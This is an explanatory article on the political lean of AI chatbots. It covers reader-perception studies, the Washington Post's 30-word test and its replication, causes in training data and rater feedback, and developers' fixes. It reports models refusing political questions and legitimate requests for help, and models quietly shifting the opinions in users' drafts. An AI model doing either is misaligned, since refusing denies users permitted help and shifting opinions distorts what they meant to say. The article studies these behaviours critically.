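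Another way to choose a reference point is to let readers decide what sounds slanted. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University put 30 political questions to 24 models. They then showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers without the models' names and collected 180,126 judgements. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured the Democratic side, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

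*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reported that Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies in the study, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Republicans thought the slant was stronger, but the Democrats' agreement is important because they had no obvious reason to complain about answers that favored their own side. On 18 of the 30 questions, readers judged nearly all the models' answers to be left-leaning.

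Readers saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's. Models from Elon Musk's xAI had the second-strongest perceived slant. Averaged over all readers, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

One of the questions described in *AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025) was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. A model from Alibaba answered that abolition "promotes fairness" and shows that human life is always valuable, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Readers saw this answer as left-leaning. They judged an answer from Google's Gemini to be neutral and one from Amazon's Nova to lean fairly far to the right.

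Hall also described a later round with models released by late summer 2025. All the major models except Gemini again appeared to lean left, and this time readers saw the most slant in Grok. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models for which he compared the parties.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall then told models to take a neutral stance. The new answers contained more words such as "complex", "balance" and "sides". Harrison reported that readers saw less slant in these answers, trusted them more and were more willing to use the model. The Polarization Research Lab found that perceived slant fell most among Republicans.

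A single instruction can therefore reduce perceived slant without any retraining. It is less clear why readers saw less slant. One of Google's neutral answers on the death penalty did differ in content, giving strong arguments for both sides. But readers may also have reacted to the cautious tone, and a model can call an issue "complex" in a text that still favours one side.

In the later round, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers without a perceived slant, contrary to the common assumption that users want their own views repeated to them. But these readers were rating answers for a study, and they may value balance less when they want help winning an argument.

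Perception is also a poor test of accuracy. Hall told Harrison that some facts and principles may need to outweigh perceptions of slant. Most of the questions were about values, so this probably had little effect on the overall result, but it would matter for a question about vaccine safety.

### The Washington Post's 30-word test

The most widely discussed test of 2026 used the same questions. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, put them to six models for *The Washington Post* and limited each answer to 30 words. He sorted the answers by hand into those that gave a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both.

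GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones in a single answer. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* listed the left-only shares for the others:

| Model | Answers with left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
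| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers. Arya was made by Gab, a right-wing social network that advertises the model's "conservative principles". Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. On trans rights, it took only the right-leaning position.

OpenAI and Google told Schaul that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more space to add context. A model that answers the question directly in thirty words has little room left for the opposing case.

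The limit can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini usually fitted both sides into the same space. It did so even when asked whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources, and it was the only model to offer an argument for conquest. The test therefore partly measured whether each model gives a direct answer or a balanced one when the two conflict.

A later replication separated the effects of the word limit, the other instructions and the choice of questions. It covered GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and with the *Post*'s instructions it got similar results. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments then fell at each step:

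| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No system prompt at all | 34% | 9% |
| No system prompt and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The first step supports Anthropic's objection. With more room, both models mentioned the other side more often, and Claude mentioned it in most of the cases where its earlier answer had not. But GPT-5.5 still gave only the left's arguments in well over half its answers, so lack of space explains only part of its result.

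The next drop was larger for GPT-5.5, although none of the remaining instructions mentioned politics. Those instructions were to write at a ninth-grade level, avoid the first person, leave out details of the prompt and not "give the essay a title". Further tests suggested that the sentence about the title mattered more than the reading level, but the differences were within the margin of error. A plausible reason is the word "essay", since school essays often argue for one side. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had used the same instructions with a longer word limit, so their readers may also have seen more one-sided answers than ordinary users would.

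The last step changed only which questions were counted. The replication kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the answer scored as left-leaning and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the one scored as right-leaning. This left 19 of the 30 questions and removed ones such as the question about conquest, where a typical Republican would also choose the "left" answer. GPT-5.5 had given left-only answers to the excluded questions about two-thirds of the time, so they had raised its score considerably. Excluding them is reasonable, but the 30% threshold is arbitrary, and a different one would change the final figure.

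Most of the one-sidedness had disappeared, but a leftward lean remained. The replication also scored the answers to the 19 questions for any preference between the two sides. In 72.6% of its answers, GPT-5.5 either preferred the left's arguments or failed to give the right's arguments proper consideration. On a separate score for overall position, 67.4% of its answers were left of centre, though only 10.5% were solidly on the left. Claude showed some leftward preference in 29.5% of its answers but always considered the other side, and 81.1% of its answers were even-handed overall.

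GPT-5.5 usually presented both sides and then moderately favoured one. The *Post*'s categories could not record that preference, so an answer that gave both sides and then endorsed the left counted as "both". The original test could therefore understate a lean as well as exaggerate one-sidedness.

The new scores also have a weakness, because the models that assigned them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, come from the companies whose older models were being tested. A human check of a small sample confirmed nearly all the labels for which arguments an answer contained. Judging whether an answer slightly favors one side is harder, and Hall found that models' ratings of political slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans.

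### Rewriting a user's own draft

In all these tests the model supplied the arguments. Many people write their own text and only want it polished, which should give the model less opportunity to add political bias. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested this with nine models from five families. They told the models to turn Twitter posts and arguments from websites on 13 contested subjects into social media posts while keeping the writer's voice and meaning.

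The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by how closely it resembled texts that people had already labelled for or against the subject. The bias in one rewrite is then:

bias = score of the rewritten text − score of the original

If rewriting moves a post on feminism from 0.70 to 0.78, the rewrite has a bias of +0.08. The post still supports feminism, but slightly more strongly. The main results exclude rewrites that switched sides, on the assumption that users would notice them.

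The models consistently shifted the views expressed in the texts, usually in similar directions. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) lists shifts towards gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and away from the death penalty and atheism. Most of these are shifts to the left in American terms, but the shift away from atheism is not.

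A tendency towards positive wording may explain some of the effect. When Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, improved the Twitter posts, it made them more favourable on every subject except atheism, and the subjects included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Making a grumpy post upbeat will tend to raise its score whichever side the writer is on.

Politics also seems to affect the rewrites. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked the models for their opinions and found a moderate correlation (0.41) between those opinions and the bias in the rewrites, with exceptions. For example, the models expressed favourable opinions of atheism but tended to make posts about it less favourable, so a questionnaire would have predicted the wrong direction of bias.

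Users could correct such shifts, but many accept the text they are given. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals and received a paragraph that a chatbot had written from their rating, notes or draft. The researchers told participants to edit it until it reflected their opinion, but participants changed only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly slightly. Some of the unedited paragraphs may have been accurate, so this doesn't show how many distortions people missed.

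Small shifts could add up if people influence one another. Tsirtsis and colleagues used a standard model of how opinions spread, in which each person repeatedly combines their original opinion with the opinions they see in other people's posts:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts they see

A high λ means that people are stubborn. If everyone's posts pass through the AI, it edits what everyone else sees, and each round of influence begins from posts that it has already moved. In the simplest version, the final shift in average opinion equals the shift from a single round of editing multiplied by:

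(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Here m is the share of a writer's position that remains after the edit. With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.7 / 0.37, or about 1.9, so a shift of 0.02 would grow to almost 0.04. When the researchers simulated opinions about abortion on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with 60% of them using the AI, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one.

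That figure depends heavily on the simulation's assumptions. The network was real, but the opinions and their spread were simulated. The simulation also assumed that people who used the AI put every post through it and that all the posts were about one subject. The result is useful as a warning that a small bias can grow, but it isn't an estimate of what has happened on any platform.

The last part of the study examined a feature that people were already using on X, a button that has Grok explain someone else's post. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated it from X's published instructions and tested it on 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against. For the posts in favour, 35% of Grok's statements supported the writer's side and 10% opposed it. For the posts against, most supported the writer's side and 4% opposed it.

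The instructions included four guidelines on what makes a good explanation, which the researchers removed one at a time. Only one, which told Grok to give "truthful and based insights" and to challenge mainstream narratives, significantly increased both the gap in how often Grok supported the writers and the gap in how often it opposed them. Without it, neither gap was statistically significant. The guideline doesn't mention abortion or any party. The same model grader scored the explanations with and without it, so a slant in the grader is unlikely to account for the change.

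## Why did language models lean left?

Nobody has established a single cause. The best evidence concerns the text that models learn from and the post-training that turns them into assistants. Experiments show that either can change a model's political answers. How much each contributed to the lean of a commercial chatbot is unknown, because companies keep most of their training data and ratings private. Researchers have mostly had to work with small open models.

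### Training text

If a model's pretraining text contains more arguments for raising the minimum wage than against it, the model will tend to continue a sentence about the minimum wage in favor of raising it, even if nobody intended this.

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested the effect by experiment. They ranked 14 existing models and continued pretraining copies of two of them, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT), each on one of six collections of text of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and left-leaning, non-political and right-leaning Reddit discussions. They removed text that a classifier marked as hateful. After the training, they gave each copy the Political Compass test.

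Training on partisan text generally moved the models toward that text's politics. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit discussions, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03 on the scale from −10 to 10. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news changed it by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to either extreme, so further training on a moderate amount of text does not easily override what a model has already learned.

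Feng and colleagues then turned the RoBERTa versions into detectors of hate speech and misinformation, using the same labelled examples for each. Overall accuracy changed little, by less than half a percentage point in one of the hate speech tests, but the political slant of the training text affected which mistakes the detectors made. The detector trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 out of 100 on hate speech against Black people, compared with 88.0 for the one trained on right-leaning Reddit discussions. On hate speech against men, the detector trained on right-leaning news did better than the one trained on left-leaning news, scoring 86.9 against 85.6. The left-leaning detectors were also more likely to flag misinformation from right-leaning outlets and less likely to flag it from CNN and the New York Times, while the right-leaning detectors did the opposite.

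Because only the extra text differed, this is good evidence that training text can cause a lean. It doesn't show that ordinary pretraining text contains enough left-leaning material to explain the chatbots' lean.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured how much there is. They chose three open models whose training data hardly overlap, took random samples of the documents and had two language models label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral:

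| Training data | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (for OLMo 3) | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 (for OLMo 3) | Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb (for Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile (for Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Example answers (for OLMo 3) | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
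| Pairs of better and worse answers (for OLMo 3) | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, although more than nine documents in ten were neutral. In tests, the classifier that labeled the documents missed left-leaning ones more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. Articles from left-leaning news outlets also outnumbered those from right-leaning outlets in the three datasets where they could be counted, a simpler check that didn't involve the classifier.

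Ceron and colleagues also checked whether the models' positions matched their training text. For eight policy areas, such as migration and the welfare state, they calculated:

stance of the text = (documents in favour − documents against) / (documents in favour + documents against)

They compared this with the models' answers to the 239 voting advice statements that Ceron had helped compile for an earlier study. The average correlation was 0.88. Both the text and the models had their weakest stance on law and order.

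This correlation is less informative than it looks. It rests on only eight policy areas, and the four pretraining datasets are so similar (an average correlation of 0.96) that Falcon's answers would probably match OLMo's training text almost as well as Falcon's own. The text and the answers may also agree because some of these policies, such as protecting the environment, are popular everywhere. A better test, expensive but possible, would be to pretrain two identical small models, one on ordinary text and one on text with equal amounts of left-leaning and right-leaning material.

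### Post-training

The lean could also come from post-training, if the example answers or the raters' choices favour one side. *ZYN* (2023) describes a small demonstration with GPT-Neo, an open model whose answers on guns had no clear direction. The average probability that its answers were against guns rose to 72% when the researchers rewarded anti-gun answers and fell to 14% when they rewarded pro-gun ones. Ordinary developers don't reward political positions so openly, so this shows only that rewards can shift a model's political answers.

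To find out what ordinary post-training does, researchers compare models before and after it. The following scores from Santurkar and colleagues use the similarity measure explained earlier, where 1 is a perfect match with a group's survey answers:

| Model | Human feedback? | Liberals | Conservatives | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (OpenAI) | No | 0.774 | 0.773 | +0.001 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | Yes | 0.721 | 0.683 | +0.038 |
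| j1-grande (AI21 Labs) | No | 0.786 | 0.800 | −0.014 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21 Labs) | Yes | 0.788 | 0.780 | +0.008 |

Both companies' models moved towards liberals' views, but AI21's moved only a little over half as far as OpenAI's. Santurkar and colleagues thought that AI21's later model still resembled models trained without human feedback. They also warned that AI21's j1-grande may already have had some post-training, which would make the change look smaller than it was.

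All such comparisons are limited because a model without post-training is bad at answering questions. In Rozado's study of 24 chat models, the five pretrained models he added for comparison gave unusable responses 42% of the time, against 11% for the chat models. Even the usable ones were hard to interpret. When he checked a sample by hand, he agreed with his program's reading of the pretrained models' answers only 56% of the time, compared with 93% for the chat models. He called the comparison inconclusive. A model could pick up a political lean in pretraining that shows only after post-training teaches it to answer coherently, even if the post-training is politically neutral.

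*Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) made a more careful comparison, giving 11 models 89 political statements in 30 different forms and letting them answer mostly in free text. In all three open families tested (Falcon, Llama and Mistral), the post-trained versions were further left than the pretrained ones, which scored near zero. But the pretrained scores were again unstable, so an average near zero doesn't necessarily mean the answers were moderate. A small Llama 2 model came out moderately left when told to give its opinion and strongly right when told "Please respond".

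The results for newer models are different. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3 took mostly the same sides before post-training as after it, but less firmly. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put models through role-playing scenarios about subjects such as forming a union at work, and had other models score the responses from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Alibaba's Qwen scored 25.7 before post-training and 26.1 after it. A deliberately balanced response scored 15.5, so the scale is skewed, but that should affect both versions of Qwen equally. Newer models may differ from older ones because they pick up some chatbot habits in pretraining, since web pages collected after 2022 include a lot of text written by chatbots.

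Developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models, so even a reward model's lean can originate in pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment in which reward models were built from different pretrained models and trained on the same ratings. Differences in values between the pretrained models persisted in the reward models. The study was about values in general, not party politics, but there is no obvious reason why politics would be an exception.

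Most of these results fit the explanation that pretraining gives models a weak, inconsistent lean and post-training makes it stronger and more consistent. Developers could test this by post-training the same model twice, once with the usual data and once with every political example removed. If the lean appeared both times, political opinions in the examples and ratings could not be the main source.

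### Who the raters were

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to write and rate answers for InstructGPT, ChatGPT's direct predecessor, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). The company told them to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. They were mostly young, college-educated, and either White or Southeast Asian, and hardly any were over 65. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the contractors' demographics roughly matched those of the groups that OpenAI's post-trained models resembled, and that people over 65 were among those the models represented worst.

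The match is suggestive, but information about the raters is limited and comes from voluntary surveys. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that only 19 people answered the satisfaction survey sent out with the survey of InstructGPT's raters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the raters for an earlier OpenAI project as "more likely to be White and American", so the mix changed between projects. The published results cover the raters' age, education and nationality, but not how they vote. Santurkar and colleagues also cautioned that different people may have rated responses for OpenAI's products.

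This is one of the easier explanations to test. A developer could have conservatives and liberals rate the same answers under the same instructions, train a separate reward model on each group's ratings, and compare the two models. If they hardly differed, the instructions or the pretrained model would matter more than who the raters were.

### Does training for truth cause a left lean?

Ratings mix several goals, and any of them could cause a lean. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, isolated one of them, truthfulness. They first had three existing reward models, trained on ordinary human ratings, score 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5. One pair contrasted a left-wing call for more regulation of business to protect consumers and the environment with a right-wing call for less regulation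 to promote innovation and growth. All three models gave the left-wing statements higher scores on average.

The researchers then trained new reward models using only true and false statements, rewarding them only for truth. The statements came from four collections: claims about people and places based on Wikipedia, school science questions, questions that often lead models to repeat common falsehoods, and simple facts written by language models. The researchers trained three sizes of Pythia on each collection, for 12 combinations, and repeated each one five times on different portions of the data. In 11 of the 12, the new reward models scored left-wing statements higher than right-wing ones.

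Political content in the training data could have caused the lean, so Fulay and colleagues searched for it with a list of keywords and read the matches. About 2% of the collection of common falsehoods and less than 1% of the other collections touched on politics. The science questions included 35 about climate change. The lean remained when the researchers left all this material out of the training.

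Writing style could also have caused the lean. If false statements and right-wing statements both contain "not" more often, a model could learn to give statements with that word lower scores and so appear biased against right-wing views. To check, the researchers trained a simple program that looks only at runs of up to three words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the facts written by language models, so style may explain that result. On the other three collections, its results had no clear relation to the reward models' results. A crude effect of wording is therefore unlikely there, but such a simple program can't detect subtler differences in tone.

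The reading that attracts most attention is that facts favour the left, so a model that gets better at recognising truth will move left. The results by subject don't support this very well. Adding the study's general effect to its separate effect for each subject gives the following leans, where negative numbers favour the left-wing statements:

| Subject | Lean of the truth-trained reward models |
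|---|---|
| Labor unions | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 |
| Climate change | −0.07 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 |

If the models leaned left because the facts favored the left, the lean should have been among the largest on climate change, where the science strongly supports one side. But the lean on unions was more than three times as large. Most of the statements also say what somebody should do, so they aren't true or false in the way that a chemistry answer is.

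The test statements may be partly responsible. GPT-3.5 wrote both the left-wing and the right-wing statements, and some of the right-wing ones sound left-wing, such as one that defends school choice in the language of families' values. When another model labelled the statements, it gave the left-wing ones an average 81% chance of being liberal, but the right-wing ones an average of only 65% for being conservative.

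Pretraining is another possible cause of the left lean. Pythia was pretrained on The Pile, which had the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents of the four pretraining datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined. Training on textbook facts might also teach the model to prefer text that resembles textbooks and encyclopedias, and left-wing statements may resemble these more. Training the same models to prefer the false statements, or to prefer correct spelling, could separate these explanations. If models trained to prefer falsehoods leaned right, truth would be the likely cause. If the models leaned left whatever they were trained to prefer, the lean would probably come from the pretrained model or the test statements.

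Larger models usually leaned further left, which may also point to pretraining as a cause. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) found that larger models agreed more with left-wing parties on Germany's best-known voting advice questionnaire. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that larger models reproduce subtle patterns in their training text better. But Faulborn and colleagues found that size had little effect within the Llama and Falcon families. Very small models also often answer political questions almost at random, so some of the increase may only reflect more consistent answers.

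### Do models lean further left than the evidence?

Economics offers a better test of whether facts explain the lean, because researchers can compare a model's answers with published findings. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) began with 10,490 findings from leading journals about whether one thing raises or lowers another. They picked out 1,056 on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. For example, the two sides typically disagree about whether a higher minimum wage reduces hiring. Of these findings, 878 agreed with one of the two sides, 57.7% with the pro-government side and 42.3% with the pro-market side.

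The evidence in this sample slightly favoured the more left-wing expectation. The researchers tested 20 models, which were right about 70.3% of the pro-government findings and 59.8% of the pro-market ones. Seventeen of the models did better on the pro-government findings, and the overall gap remained when the researchers compared questions of similar difficulty. They concluded that the models were biased towards government intervention.

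A model could produce almost exactly this gap without leaning further left than the published evidence. Suppose it works out 30% of the answers and guesses the rest, picking the pro-government result 57.7% of the time because published findings usually point that way. It would then get 30 + 0.7 × 57.7 = 70.4% of the pro-government findings right, and 30 + 0.7 × 42.3 = 59.6% of the pro-market ones. The example is simplified, since the models could also answer that there was no effect or a mixed one, but it shows that the difference in accuracy is weak evidence of political bias.

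The models' mistakes are more informative, because guessing of this kind would lead to about as many mistakes in one direction as in the other. Pro-government mistakes outnumbered pro-market ones by 2.3% of all mistakes for closed models and 7.3% for open ones, which suggests a small but real lean beyond what the evidence supports. Two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, were slightly more accurate on pro-market findings, so the pattern isn't inevitable.

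### Explanations with less direct evidence

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left. Honesty means following expert consensus, including on climate change and vaccines, where parts of the right reject it. Harmlessness means avoiding exclusion and prejudice, which are central concerns of the left. Developers' guidelines also don't mention values that matter more to conservatives, such as loyalty, authority and the sacred.

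"Must" is too strong, because Google also trains its models to be honest and harmless, yet American readers judged the models' answers close to neutral. Hagendorff also relies on the finding by Fulay and colleagues, who could not say what caused the lean they measured. Deference to experts could still explain part of the lean, and researchers could test this on questions where experts disagree with much of the left. Most economists oppose rent control, for example, so a model that defers to experts should oppose it too, while a model with a general left lean should support it.

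Training a model to avoid hateful text could also make it lean left. Some right-wing positions on immigration or gender may share vocabulary with abuse, so a model that has learned to avoid the abuse might avoid those positions too. This would explain a lean on those subjects better than one on taxes or welfare, but chat models also leaned left on economic questions. Researchers could measure how far the effect spreads by removing the examples about hate from post-training and testing each subject separately.

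The helpful assistant persona might itself move a model left, because post-training rewards a patient, caring and inclusive tone, and text in that tone may more often express left-wing views. Rozado's early study of word embeddings found a similar association, with "generous" closer to the liberal end and "uncompassionate" closer to the conservative end. Rozado later suggested that a model may apply cultural norms from non-political examples to political questions. A developer could test whether tone has this effect by training one copy of a model on warm answers about cooking and computers, and another on blunt answers to the same questions. If only the warm copy moved left, tone would be a cause.

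The fact that chatbots serve people in many countries is a weaker explanation for their leftward lean. A position that is left-wing in America may be ordinary elsewhere, but models also agreed most with left-wing parties in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. And a model that matched world opinion would probably be more conservative than Americans on some subjects, such as homosexuality. Comparing the same answers with surveys from dozens of countries would show which public, if any, the models resemble.

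Many critics blame the politics of developers' staff, who choose the data, write the rating guidelines and decide which answers look wrong. The evidence is indirect, and some of it counts against this explanation. In the role-playing test by Khetan and Khetan, Chinese and American models leaned left to a similar degree, with DeepSeek at 37.3 and Meta's Llama at 38.6, though their developers work in very different political settings. Only Grok scored on the right, at −7.8, not significantly different from zero. Arya, from a right-wing company, still gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers to *The Washington Post*.

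Developers may also have copied a lean from one another. Rozado points out that many used ChatGPT's answers as training examples, which could have passed its lean on to models built by people with different politics. He doubts that this explains every model's lean, and stresses that his results are not evidence of deliberate bias. A company could measure the influence of its staff by having two politically different teams write rating guidelines independently and then training the same model under each, but nobody outside the companies can run that test on a leading chatbot.

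## How have developers tried to correct the lean?

Developers have mostly tried to correct the lean through post-training and the system prompt. They have published a good deal about how they want their chatbots to handle politics, but much less about how much any single method changed the answers. Academic experiments on smaller models are better documented, and they show that a model's lean is easy to move in either direction.

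### Reinforced calibration of GPT-2

Liu and colleagues, who measured the slant of GPT-2's writing in 2021, also tried to reduce it without retraining the model. Their method, reinforced calibration, adjusts the numbers inside GPT-2 that represent the text so far before the model generates the next word. It makes this adjustment in 15 small steps towards a higher reward for neutral text.

They tried two rewards. One used lists of 250 typically liberal and 250 typically conservative words, and favoured words that were far from both lists and equally far from each. The other used a classifier trained on articles from liberal and conservative news outlets. If p is the probability that the classifier gives to whichever side it thinks more likely, the reward is:

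reward = −log(p)

Text that the classifier is 90% sure is liberal earns 0.11. Text that it can't place at all, with p at 50%, earns 0.69, which is the maximum. The program combines the rewards for the last few words and subtracts a penalty for moving away from GPT-2's usual word choices. In simplified form, it maximises:

λ × reward − divergence from the original GPT-2

Without the penalty, the model could earn a high reward by writing nonsense that belongs to neither side.

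The classifier worked better than the word lists. Liu and colleagues measured how much the slant varied by topic. The classifier cut the overall score from 1.94 to 0.38, and the score for immigration, the worst case, from 4.27 to 0.33. The word lists cut the overall score to 0.90 but worsened the scores for elections and for social issues such as abortion.

Readers noticed much less change. On a scale from 1 (extremely unbiased) to 7 (extremely biased), 170 readers rated the original passages 4.72 and the calibrated ones about 4.2. One reason may be that the classifier supplying the reward and the one scoring the results were trained on the same news articles, so the method was partly optimising for its own test. The measure also compares topics with each other, so a model that was equally liberal on every topic would score a perfect zero.

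It is unclear whether the correction made the writing worse. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, roughly doubled. But Liu and colleagues calculated it with models trained on GPT-2's unaltered output, so any change of style would have raised it. Readers found the classifier-guided passages better written than the originals.

### Instructions to human raters

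Once chatbots depended on human ratings, developers could try to correct a lean by telling raters what to favour. After users complained about ChatGPT's politics, OpenAI explained its approach in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (February 2023). Its reviewers could not cover every question, so they used written guidelines to rate answers to a range of examples, and the model generalised from those ratings. OpenAI said that the guidelines told reviewers not to favour any political group, and that any biases that still emerged were "bugs, not features".

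OpenAI also published the part of its reviewer guidelines that dealt with politics. Reviewers were to prefer answers that described the views of various people and movements, and to avoid answers that "judge one group as good or bad", as Kopytoff (2023) reported in *‘I can’t answer that’*. If a user asked for an argument for some position, ChatGPT should usually write it. One example in the guidelines was an argument for using more fossil fuels, which ChatGPT should write without qualifiers. The exceptions were inflammatory or dangerous causes, such as genocide.

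The document was three pages long and dated from July 2022, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). That was four months before ChatGPT's release, so the early tests probably found a left lean in a model whose reviewers already had instructions to be neutral.

A political lean could arise in at least two ways. Reviewers have to decide for themselves what counts as taking a side, and someone who regards a policy as common sense may not notice that an answer assumes it. The model may also generalise in ways that nobody intended. OpenAI promised clearer instructions about bias and controversial figures, but its post included no measurements, so it is unclear how much the new instructions helped.

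### Refusals and disclaimers

The simplest way to stop a chatbot from taking sides is to reward it for declining to answer. In Rozado's tests from the winter of 2023–24, 31% of the responses from Claude Instant, a smaller Anthropic model, were unusable, mostly because it refused to answer. The rate was slightly higher for GPT-4 and below 1% for one version of Gemini.

Refusing to give political opinions harms users most when the model also starts refusing requests for information or help with writing. A student who has to argue for tariffs in a debate, for example, gets no help. A model that learns from examples can easily overgeneralise in this way. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2023 post that ChatGPT sometimes refused requests it should have accepted.

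Disclaimers are milder than refusals, since the user still gets an answer. But conceding the other side's best point weakens a speech, and the model may add such concessions more often to one side's speeches than to the other's. Neither method removes a lean from the answers the model does give.

Developers later began to treat unnecessary refusals as part of the problem. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five forms of bias, one of which is declining a political question without a valid reason.

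### OpenAI's Model Spec

Since 2024 OpenAI has published a much longer standard, the Model Spec, for how its models should behave in general. The February 2025 version had a section headed "Assume an objective point of view". TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes its central idea as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". Another rule, listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, required the model to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion.

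Both were "user-level" rules, meaning they apply by default but a user can override them. Someone who asks for a fiercely one-sided column should therefore get one. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes the same approach as objectivity by default combined with strong user controls.

OpenAI's current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. It arranges its guidance around five values, including minimising harm and being faithful to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Users can still override user-level rules.

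The hardest part of applying the objectivity rule is judging which viewpoints are significant and which sources are reliable, and conservatives and liberals disagree about both. A model could follow the rule and still lean left if it treated the New York Times as more reliable than Fox News.

A written standard also has no effect until training makes the model follow it. In an early test, OpenAI's models followed the Spec significantly better than its best system of the previous May had, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. OpenAI attributed most of the improvement to better training, but some of it may have come from changes to the rules. The test covered the whole Spec, not just politics. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Model Spec* (2025) that its released models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. GPT-5.5 still favoured the left's arguments in most of its answers when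 researchers repeated *The Washington Post*'s test without the word limit, so its behaviour still did not match the standard in 2026.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic calls its standard a constitution. Early versions were lists of short principles, such as an instruction to choose the most helpful, honest and harmless response. According to *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, a language model compared answers against these principles, and its judgements replaced human ratings. This avoids relying on the politics of a few dozen raters, but the grading model may have its own political lean.

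In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution that describes the character it wants Claude to have. On politics, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information, use neutral words and generally keep its opinions to itself unless asked, as many professionals do when they deal with the public.

Anthropic had set out much the same standards two months earlier in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Claude should be able to pass what Anthropic calls the Ideological Turing Test by describing each side's views in ways its supporters would recognise and endorse. It should also be willing to make the best case for most viewpoints. These standards cover Anthropic's own products, and businesses that build on Claude can set different ones.

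Claude should represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". This condition guards against false balance, since Claude need not give equal time to the claim that vaccines cause autism. But the dispute then shifts to whether a consensus exists. That is fairly easy to establish for vaccines and much harder for moral questions, where people on each side may think every decent person already agrees with them.

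### Character training

Anthropic has trained models on politically relevant character traits since early 2024. It writes first-person descriptions of how Claude should behave and uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that match them more closely. When the company introduced the method, it had Claude write messages that users might send, produce several answers to each and rank them by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic then trained a reward model on the rankings, so the process needed no human ratings, though researchers still checked the results.

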